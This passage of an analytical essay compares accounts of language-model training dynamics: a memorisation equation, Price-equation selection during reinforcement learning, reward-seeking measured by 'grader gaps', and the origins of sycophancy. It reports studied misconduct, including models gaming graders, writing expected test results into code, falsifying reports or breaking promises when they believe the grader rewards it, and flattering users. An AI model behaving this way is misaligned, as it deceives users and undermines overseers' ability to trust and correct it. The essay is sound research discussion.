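Suppose there are two colours and only two training urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%. The network is shown ten balls, six of them red. The general method estimates a 58% chance that the next ball is red. The memorising method calculates that the 80% urn is sixteen times as likely as the other, and estimates a 76% chance. The 76% estimate is better if the balls come from one of the training urns, but worse if they come from a new urn with 60% red balls.

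The other two tasks were to work out a linear relationship from examples and to sort items into two categories. In all three, the networks mostly behaved like a mixture of a memorising strategy and a general one. Wurgaft and colleagues predict the mixture with this equation:

log odds of memorising = *γN*^(1−*α*) × Δ*L* − Δ*K*

Here *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is, and Δ*K* is how much more complex that strategy is. The researchers estimated complexity by writing each strategy as a computer program and compressing the program and its data with ordinary file compressors. They had to fit three numbers for each setting: *α*, *γ* and a third that determines how heavily complexity counts.

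This is nearly the same trade-off as in singular learning theory. Early in training, complexity matters most, so the network uses the simpler, general method. Later, the memorising strategy's lower loss outweighs its complexity, and the network switches to it. A network trained on more urns needs a larger table to memorise them, so it switches later.

The equation predicted the networks' answers closely without using their weights. Its predictions explained 97% of the variation in answers on the linear task, agreed with 92% of answers on the sorting task, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with answers about urns. The researchers fitted the three numbers on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and the equation also predicted the remaining 20% well.

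The equation also made new predictions. If *α* is 0.5, for example, doubling the extra complexity quadruples the training that a network needs before it starts to memorise. The time before the switch should therefore grow faster than the number of urns, and it did, though the last two switches came later than predicted. Researchers had claimed in an earlier study that a network trained on enough different tasks only gets closer to the general method. The equation implies that even such a network drifts slowly towards memorising, and Wurgaft and colleagues observed this drift.

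These results come from tiny networks that represented each token with 64 numbers, whereas GPT-3 used 12,288. The networks also learned from artificial data, for which the researchers could list the best strategies in advance. Nobody has such a list for a chatbot that comments on a poem. The equation also doesn't apply to the very beginning of training, and the researchers chose the cut-off by a rule of thumb.

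Two strategies may not be enough even for simple tasks. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes networks that ended up with a hybrid of memorising and using the prompt. Each strategy also helped the other develop, whereas the equation treats them only as competing. Wurgaft and colleagues think their approach could extend to more strategies, which seems plausible if researchers can identify them.

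### Will the model lie?

The main objection to all three programmes is that they predict loss, curvature or the mixture of two known strategies, whereas people want to know whether a model will lie or flatter them. Two models with the same loss could differ completely in this respect.

A defender could answer that population genetics also began with cases that seemed too simple to matter. In 1924 J. B. S. Haldane used a model of a single gene in a large, randomly mating population to calculate that the dark form of the peppered moth must have had about 50% more surviving offspring than the pale form to take over near Manchester as quickly as it did. Many biologists doubted that the advantage could be so large, but field experiments in the 1950s showed that birds in polluted woods ate pale moths much more often than dark ones. Fisher's argument about sons and daughters was just as simple,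 and Hamilton later adapted it to fig wasps by changing one assumption.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the networks are too small or the tasks too artificial, but a less convincing one to the complaint about what the theories predict. Haldane's equation was simple, but it was about the colour of moths, which was what people wanted to explain. Even perfectly accurate scaling laws would still predict loss rather than what a model will do.

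Singular learning theory fits the comparison better, because its solutions could be traits such as flattery. To use it this way, researchers would have to measure the loss and complexity of flattery in a real network instead of using the invented numbers 0.15 and 20. They could start with small models and data in which a user is occasionally wrong. If they estimated both values for the flattering and the honest solutions, they could predict how many examples it takes for training to favor the honest one. They could then test the prediction by training new models with more and fewer examples than that.

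A more direct attempt is *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which derives an equation for how a model's score for aligned behaviour changes during training. It implies that a model that has lost its good behaviour will regain it faster than it first learned it, because the earlier training still affects which answers the model considers likely. OpenAI's finding that about 200 harmless examples could undo emergent misalignment fits this, although it doesn't compare the two speeds. Someone first has to decide which answers count as aligned. The equation describes how quickly that behaviour changes, but doesn't explain why bad advice about cars should lead a model to recommend robbing a bank.

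### Strong where the predictions are narrow

The three programmes rule out hypotheses better than simulator theory does. A network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 whose sharpest curvature settled at 40 would contradict their predictions, as would a small network that memorised its urns first and generalised later. Singular learning theory is easier to defend against bad results, because its supporters can blame the gap between Bayesian inference and real training, or a poor estimate of *k*.

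They also derive their predictions from shared premises. Wurgaft and colleagues used one equation for three tasks, and the formula for free energy applies to any network. But few of the derivations so far lead to a prediction about a chatbot, and the exponents of the scaling laws aren't derived from anything.

Wurgaft's equation is the best example in language model research of predicting where a finding should hold. It gives the switch to memorising as a function of the number of tasks and the length of training, and its predictions were correct for combinations of the two that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. Scaling laws are less reliable in this respect, because they hold within a family of similar models and the exponent may change outside it.

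Scaling laws help engineers tell expected results from surprising ones. If a new model's loss is well above the predicted curve, they have good reason to look for a mistake. But no scaling law would have made emergent misalignment more or less surprising.

The programmes are weakest at linking findings across domains of behaviour. The trade-off between loss and complexity appears in both singular learning theory and the work on urns, which is encouraging. But finding that a network has started to memorise urns doesn't change what anyone should expect about its honesty. Simulator theory is better at linking findings across domains.

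Reinforcement learning creates a further difficulty, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. The formula for free energy assumes that the *n* examples come from a fixed source. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so the source changes as the model changes. A model that has begun to flatter will produce more flattering answers, and if users reward them, the next round of training will contain even more.

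## Can selection during reinforcement learning explain a model's habits?

Suppose a model tries the same arithmetic question eight times during reinforcement learning and gets it right three times. In a common version of the method, training makes answers more likely if they scored above the average for that question and less likely if they scored below it. Over thousands of questions, whatever tends to produce high-scoring answers becomes more common. This resembles natural selection, with answers in place of animals and scores in place of offspring. Some safety researchers therefore try to explain a model's habits by asking which behaviour the scores favoured.

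They mostly have bad habits in mind. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, mentions models that write the expected test results straight into a program, train on the questions they will be tested on, and play down problems with their work.

### Traits that nobody rewarded

Darwin noticed that people who breed animals for one trait also "modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, argue that the same thing happens to language models. They derive an equation for it, which turns out to be one that George Price published in 1970 for evolving populations:

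Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

Here *s* is how much of a trait an answer has, for instance 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. *T* is the average of *s* over all the answers the model might give, and Δ*T* is the change in that average after one training step. *ω* is an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. E is the average over the model's answers before the step, and Δ*s* is any change in the trait score of the same answer. For traits of the text, Δ*s* is zero because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model writes it, so the second term matters only for traits that researchers measure inside the network.

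Suppose training rewards only correct answers, and one step changes the probabilities like this:

| Answer | Before | *ω* | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user, correct | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Agrees with the user, wrong | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Disagrees, correct | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Disagrees, wrong | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

Agreement rises from 40% to 44%, so the covariance is 0.04. Nobody rewards agreement, but it spreads because users are right more often than the model is when it disagrees with them.

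Soubki and colleagues tested this on a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and was rewarded only for correct answers. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 training steps, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint on a separate set of questions. The changes the equation gave for each step added up to nearly the change the researchers measured directly.

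That match is less impressive than it sounds, because calculating *ω* requires the model's probabilities after the step. The equation therefore describes a change that has already happened. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, a 2026 paper on selection in many kinds of system, calls the Price equation "an accounting correspondence" rather than a law of how things evolve.

The example also leaves out the most worrying part of the result, which is that the real models followed wrong hints more and more. In the table, answers that agree with a mistaken user become rarer, as they should when training punishes them. Presumably the real models had learned a general habit of following hints, which helps a model that is bad at arithmetic. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, while a hint might be right 50% of the time. This habit appears in the equation as a higher *ω*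 for the wrong answers, but the equation doesn't explain why *ω* was higher.

### One network, many variants

The comparison with evolution starts to fail because answers don't have offspring. A training step adjusts weights that all of the model's answers share, so rewarding one answer can change the probability of answers the model has never given.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), agents played a game in which a key usually worked but a hammer was sometimes better. In one run, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching to the hammer under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. How often an agent had tried the hammer in a situation barely predicted whether it would improve there. This differs from natural selection, which can't favour a variant that no animal has.

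The agents did have to see the hammer work somewhere. When switching to the hammer was very rare in the text they first learned from, reinforcement learning made them rely on the key even more. But in one set-up, when switches made up 1 in 23 of the decisions in that text, the agents learned to switch in nine out of ten runs.

Developers also choose the scores, so reinforcement learning is more like dog breeding than natural selection. This helps the theory, because a company can look up every score it gave.

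A more basic difficulty is deciding what selection acts on. Hamilton could count copies of genes, but *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from late 2025, uses "cognitive patterns" instead. It defines these as computations inside an AI that influence its actions, such as one that makes a robot grab rubbish it sees in front of it (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). Betley, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, thinks that better terms of this kind could improve alignment research. But there is no agreed way to tell where one pattern ends and the next begins. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) considers the similar idea that selection acts on circuits, which are groups of connected parts within a network. He or she warns that the predictions vary greatly with what one counts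 as a circuit and as its environment, and that the obvious choices don't seem consistent.

### Why variety could favour a general strategy

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common, a question that researchers had mostly argued about in words. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy, which can succeed in programming, medicine or poetry, is *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader (the program or model that gives the score)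 rewards and producing it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose every training environment has its own trick, which succeeds 90% of the time there and is useless elsewhere, while reward-seeking succeeds 60% of the time in every environment. The model chooses between reward-seeking and the environment's trick in proportion to their weights, and each trick starts with a thousand times the weight of reward-seeking. Each round of training multiplies a strategy's weight by 1 + 0.02 × its success rate. The company can afford 1,000 rounds in total.

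| Environments | Rounds in each | Weight of each trick | Weight of reward-seeking | How often the model seeks reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 56 million | 152 | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 500 | 7,480 | 152 | 2% |
| 4 | 250 | 86 | 152 | 64% |
| 10 | 100 | 6 | 152 | 96% |

Each environment has a trick that works better there than reward-seeking. Reward-seeking still prevails when there are enough environments, because every round strengthens it, while a trick is strengthened only by rounds in its own environment. With ten environments, the model ends up succeeding about 61% of the time.

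The example leaves out that many training methods reward an answer only for beating the average. Once the average success rate reaches 60%, reward-seeking would stop gaining, and the tricks would catch up if training continued long enough. So the example supports the prediction only for a limited amount of training.

The result also depends heavily on how inclined the model is to seek reward before training. If it were initially a million times less inclined, it would seek reward only about 2% of the time after training in ten environments. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, more variety can compensate for a lower starting probability. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

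### Different motives, same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that people with very different expectations about AI used the same argument. Some expected powerful AIs to want reward for its own sake. Others thought reward gives a model a collection of habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. Still others expected an almost arbitrary long-term goal. An AI with any of these motives could behave in ways that training reinforces. Even one with a strange long-term goal has a reason to do good work during training, since its developers might otherwise change the goal.

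Suppose three coding assistants write the same correct program and get the same score. One does it to help the user, one to please the grader, and one to avoid being retrained before it can pursue a goal of its own. If a single model has all three motives in the proportions 90 to 9 to 1, and each leads to equally good programs, selection favors none of them. A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that such motives could lead to radically different outcomes once the model is in use.

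Selection therefore can't be the whole explanation. The explanation also has to include which motives a model had before reinforcement learning, and how common they were. The research group Geodesic studies this in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, where one main idea is that the rich get richer. *Puria's Shortform* (2026) describes how that might work for motives: a rewarded action strengthens whichever motive led to it, at the expense of the others. A motive that the model often acts on at the start would then get most of the reinforcement, even if acting on the others would have been rewarded just as much.

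The motives earn different scores when the grader makes mistakes. If a reward-seeker exploits those mistakes and succeeds 92% of the time, while a helpful model succeeds 90% of the time, the multiplication rule from the example raises the odds of reward-seeking about fiftyfold over 10,000 rounds. But even then it isn't clear exactly which motive has become more common. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes wanting a high reward for the whole training episode from wanting a high return on each action, and doesn't give the first special status. The later post on the behavioral selection model also acknowledges that the model leaves out what might happen when an AI reflects on its own motives.

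### Setting the grader against everyone else

When a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that seeks reward behaves the same as a model with the intended goal. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues gave models the belief that the grader rewarded the opposite of what the developers or users wanted (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026).

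The researchers describe a model that was asked for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model reasoned that it should answer 4. Such cases are suggestive, but models may discount information in a prompt, and their written reasoning doesn't always show why they gave an answer. The researchers therefore used invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks to train beliefs about graders into models.

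They made two copies of each model. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the share of comprehensions in the first copy's programs minus the share in the second's. If the shares are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If a model used comprehensions only because its training text discussed them often, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero.

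Højmark and colleagues applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. The gap stayed small when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, so the model hadn't just become more sensitive to authority in general.

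The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded also affected its honesty. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The early version behaved much the same whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task at all costs, but the late version's behaviour depended heavily on that belief. If a developer tested the late version's honesty, it might therefore keep its promises only because it had guessed what the test was for.

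The researchers checked their measure on models whose habits they knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward, and its grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The original's gap means that a positive gap isn't by itself a sign that a model has learned to cheat. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes cheating from seeking reward. A well-known program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was cheating but had no concept of a reward, while a model that decides against cheating because the grader might notice is seeking reward without cheating.

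The o3 result fits the selection account, but it comes from one training run. Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the number of environments, so the result doesn't test the prediction about variety. The late versions might also have been better at applying what they had read about graders in particular, and the comparisons between other authorities can't rule this out.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a course project that tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This doesn't refute the o3 result, since the two models differ in many ways, presumably including how much reinforcement learning they had.

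### Predicting which habits spread

The account is fairly good for deriving predictions from shared premises. Someone who knew only how often the hints were right could have predicted that a model whose hints were right 90% of the time would learn to follow them more than one whose hints were right 10% of the time. The same reasoning applies to any habit that correlates with high scores.

Only part of this account can rule hypotheses out. The Price equation holds for every possible training step, so no result could contradict it, but the prediction about variety could be wrong. To test it, researchers could train copies of a model on one kind of task or on a hundred, with the same computing power and equally reliable graders, and compare their grader gaps. Equal gaps would count against the prediction.

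A habit that lowers the score can still spread as a side effect of one that raises it, because the whole network shares its weights. But researchers who identify the helpful habit only afterwards can explain almost anything this way, which is what Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of doing. For example, Soubki and colleagues suggest that such hitchhiking could explain emergent misalignment. To predict it, they would have to show before training that bad advice about cars and advice to rob a bank are connected in the network.

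This limits how well the account can separate expected findings from surprising ones. It makes cheating on badly designed tests unsurprising, and if a habit seemed to lower a model's reward in every environment, it would give researchers a reason to check the data again. It is less helpful for habits that appear in situations very different from anything the developers scored.

If selection explains a model's habits, where a finding holds should depend on the variety of the tasks, the amount of training and how common the habit was beforehand. Nobody has yet used these factors to work out how much reinforcement learning Olmo 3 would need before it sided with the grader as o3 did.

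The o3 study also provides some evidence that the account can link findings across domains. The late version was more responsive to the grader both in how it chose between two ways of writing a list and in whether it kept a promise to a supervisor. Someone who had seen only the first result and attributed it to reward-seeking would have had good reason to check the second.

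## Where do the accounts predict different things?

A language model is *sycophantic* when it tells users what they want to hear, for example by dropping a correct answer because the user disagrees. Researchers have measured this habit at nearly every stage of training, and three of the accounts lead to different expectations about it. (The mathematics of learning doesn't lead to one yet, because nobody has measured the loss and complexity of flattery in a real chatbot.)

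If next-token prediction explains sycophancy, a model should agree with people about as often as agreement occurs in its training text. After "I think the answer is B", B is probably more common in that text than C, so base models should already be sycophantic. If a persona explains it, agreement should rise and fall with flattery, warmth and other traits of an eager-to-please character. If selection explains it, agreement should grow during reinforcement learning in proportion to how strongly the scores reward it.

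### Before post-training

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions. A year later the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tried to explain such disagreements by testing 13 versions of open models, from before and after post-training, on multiple-choice questions. Some prompts included a sentence like "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong.

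A model changes its answer only if the sentence shifts it by more than its original answer's lead. Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, a base model's answer leads by 1 and the sentence shifts it by 2, while the post-trained version's answer leads by 6 and the sentence shifts it by 4. Only the base model changes its answer, although the sentence shifted it half as much. Counting changed answers can therefore make a confident model look independent even when the sentence affects it more.

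Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, as measured by the push. They also ranked sources in much the same order as their post-trained versions. Ten comparisons, such as whether a professor counts for more than an unreliable stranger, gave the same result before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases. Even "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B, had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. That looks more like a text predictor reusing a word it has just seen than eagerness to please.

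The results were different when the user objected to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Post-trained models changed more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. Yao and colleagues conclude that deferring to a claim in the prompt comes from pre-training, while giving in to an objection comes from post-training. If so, next-token prediction would explain the first behavior but not the second.

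Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about models giving in when users disagree. They followed 30 open models through 741 stages of training. In one of their stories, someone bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's verdict themselves, had the user disagree, and asked for the verdict again. Most models already gave in before post-training, which then changed how much they gave in by a median of 11 percentage points, up or down. The two studies may disagree because a model gives up a verdict more easily when it didn't reach that verdict itself.

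The content of the training text seems to matter. OLMo 3 7B became much more likely to give in to a user's disagreement when its developers added text containing instructions late in pre-training. Before then, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 points, and 2,000 training steps later it raised that chance by 59 points. The model was still being trained to predict the next token, so this supports the next-token account. But Apertus 8B stayed fairly firm throughout pre-training, even though its training text also included some instructions.

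Qwen2.5 is another exception. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often models followed misleading cues, including a user's wrong suggestion. Four of five base models did so no more than 4% as often as their post-trained versions, but the fifth, Qwen2.5, did so more often than its post-trained version. (These are raw counts, so a base model that answered few questions correctly without the cue had few chances to be misled by it.) Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier chat models to write some of its pre-training text, so the base model may have learned to predict sycophantic chatbots.

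The next-token expectation is about how often people agree with each other in the training text, but none of these studies counted this. Researchers could count it in OLMo's training text, which is public.

### One eager-to-please character?

In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite, and keep the answers that clearly follow the prompt. They subtract the average activity for the opposite from the average for the trait. Adding the resulting vector to the network's activity makes the model show more of the trait.

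Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method to base models and applied it to 17 stages of OLMo 3's pre-training. They could extract working vectors, including one for sycophancy, after only 0.22% of pre-training. Vectors from early in pre-training could still steer the finished chatbot. One would expect this under the persona selection model, which holds that post-training selects among characters the network can already play. But the experiment shows only that the vector can make a model sycophantic, and the finished model's ordinary sycophancy might have another cause.

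Some evidence suggests that the traits go together. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters and found that in nine of them, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, with an average effect of d = 0.757. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training also made models more sycophantic. The instructions for making the training replies warmer required the facts to stay the same, so the models presumably didn't learn sycophancy from false statements in the training data.

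However, most of the 13 models became less sycophantic when they played a character than when they didn't. Their default Assistant may be an unusually agreeable character, or some of its sycophancy may have little to do with character.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that agreeing with users and praising them correspond to different directions in a network. They could strengthen or weaken either behavior without affecting the other. This is evidence against a single eager-to-please trait causing both, though one character could still have two traits that training usually changes together.

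*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check whether they change together, using three tests run on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at each stage of training. The table shows the average across the three models. *Preference training* takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

| Behaviour | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
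|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user argues | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates the user or avoids criticism when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The models became more agreeable about opinions and gentler in their advice, but harder to talk out of a correct answer. People who become more eager to please don't usually change that way. A defender of the persona account could reply that the models also got better at the maths and medicine questions, and so had more reason to stand firm.

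The users in this test gave reasons and cited sources, while those in Yao's only expressed doubt. That difference could explain why the base models' 68% also looks inconsistent with Yao's finding that base models mostly keep their answers.

### Rewarding agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what selection should do. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows with its reward. If a model agrees with a user's false claim with probability *p*, then after training

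new probability = *pA* / (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*)

where *A* is the average weight of the agreeing answers and *C* that of the answers that correct the user. Suppose agreeing answers get twice the weight. A model that agreed 30% of the time will then agree 0.6 ÷ 1.3 = 46% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will only reach 2%. If the correcting answers get twice the weight instead, 30% falls to 18%.

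Shapira and colleagues tested this with publicly available reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they collected 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

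So selecting the best of several answers works as expected, but unlike training, it doesn't change the network. Yang's results on preference training fit the account less well. In all three models, the preferred answers looked more sycophantic than the rejected ones by an internal measure similar to a persona vector, yet the training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in the final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check and so presumably didn't reward agreeing with someone about politics.

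The clearest test comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 different ways. OLMo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. (On the same two versions of the model, Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points with their own test of giving in, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.)

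The preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Selecting on visible agreement should therefore have made OLMo 3 less sycophantic.

How often the trained model gave in to users depended on which models had written the answers in its training data. In about half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, every rejected answer. The large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that training favoured the tiny model's answers, the trained model gave in 0.6% of the time. Across 15 pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained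 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

The researchers derived this measure from the mathematics of preference training, which pushes a model towards whatever distinguishes one writer from the other. The training therefore selects for resemblance to a writer rather than for agreement. A supporter of the persona account could say that the answers are evidence about the character that wrote them, much as insecure code is evidence about its writer in emergent misalignment. Both descriptions fit, but only the mathematical one gave a number to test. The persona account also doesn't explain why the larger model was more sycophantic in the first place.

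This result also complicates Yang's main conclusion that preference training is less responsible for sycophancy than the earlier training on example answers. Other chatbots that had already been through preference training wrote many of those examples, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sycophancy could have entered through those examples.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update four days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

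In its "early assessment", OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on the usual tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy.

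This supports the selection account better than the others. The scores changed, and the behaviour changed in the expected direction. Next-token prediction doesn't explain why one version of GPT-4o was so much worse than the previous one. But OpenAI published no figures that separate the ratings from the other changes, so nobody outside the company can check whether sycophancy grew in proportion to the reward.

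The symptoms also appeared together, as they would in an eager-to-please character. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described a "default personality" and warned that good qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. However, thumbs-up ratings could have rewarded flattery and encouragement separately, so their appearing together is only weak evidence for a persona.

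### Origins and mechanisms

Some of this disagreement disappears if training pressures are the ultimate explanation and personas the proximate one. The ratings could explain why GPT-4o became sycophantic, and an eager-to-please persona could explain how the network produced the flattery.

Next-token prediction and selection are still rival explanations of where sycophancy comes from, and each seems to explain some of it. The mechanism is also uncertain, because a model could have separate habits of praising, agreeing and giving in rather than a persona, as Vennemeyer's results suggest.

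Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to settle the question shouldn't start inside the network. Marr placed two levels below the computational level, one describing the procedure a system uses and the other describing the parts that carry it out. Friedman and Duede think that researchers who look for beliefs or desires in a network's parts often can't rule out other interpretations, because they haven't studied how the whole system behaves in different situations.

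A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief is supposed to follow the evidence. A tool that detects which statements a network treats as true could be detecting either acceptance or belief. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

Friedman and Duede borrow the argument from neuroscience. One of their examples is a fish that senses its surroundings with an electric field. Researchers had studied its nervous system with signals that covered the whole fish. After watching it hunt, they realised that prey produces much narrower signals, and when they tested those, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

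The same approach helps with sycophancy. When a model tells a user "you're right", it may have changed its estimate of the answer, or it may be agreeing without changing it. A model that has been persuaded should give up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones. In Yao's experiment, when the user named a different answer, OLMo 2 switched to it on all the questions where it had been most certain. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5 switched on only about a quarter of such questions. Persuasion is a plausible explanation for Qwen2.5, but not for OLMo 2. A persona vector for sycophancy would not have revealed this difference by itself.

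Studying behaviour can't answer every question either. GPT-2 and Pythia make similar predictions through different internal processes, so two equally sycophantic models could also work differently inside. Friedman and Duede accept that studying a network's parts is useful, as long as hypotheses about behaviour guide that work.

### Which account applies to a new case?

A division of labour helps with prediction only if researchers can decide in advance which account to use. In Blank's experiment, the content of the preferred answers gave a reason to expect less sycophancy, and the identity of their writers gave a reason to expect more. The writers' identity mattered more, but no existing rule would have let a developer predict that. A model might also seek reward, a tendency that seemed to increase in o3, and so flatter people wherever it believes the grader likes flattery, regardless of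 what earned a high score before. With this many accounts available, researchers can nearly always find one that fits the result.

Even a correct rule about the amount of sycophancy would not predict where it appears. Hermes 3 had a 94% chance of changing its verdict when the user disagreed about the peanut cookies, compared with 12% after a neutral remark. For Meta's own chat model, built on the same base model, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%. Huang and Cai found that the best predictor of which questions a finished model will be sycophantic on is usually an earlier version of the same model from late in post-training. This is useful for testing, but it doesn't explain why the sycophancy appears on those questions.

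Researchers could look for a rule by varying the two influences in Blank's experiment separately. They could keep the same two writers but change how often the preferred answer accepts a user's false premise, from 10% of the relevant pairs to 90%, then repeat this with equally sycophantic writers. The results would show how much visible agreement it takes to outweigh a given difference between writers. They could use that figure to predict the result for a new pair of writers, then try the method on another habit, such as wordiness. If the balance were completely different for every habit, developers would have to measure each one separately.
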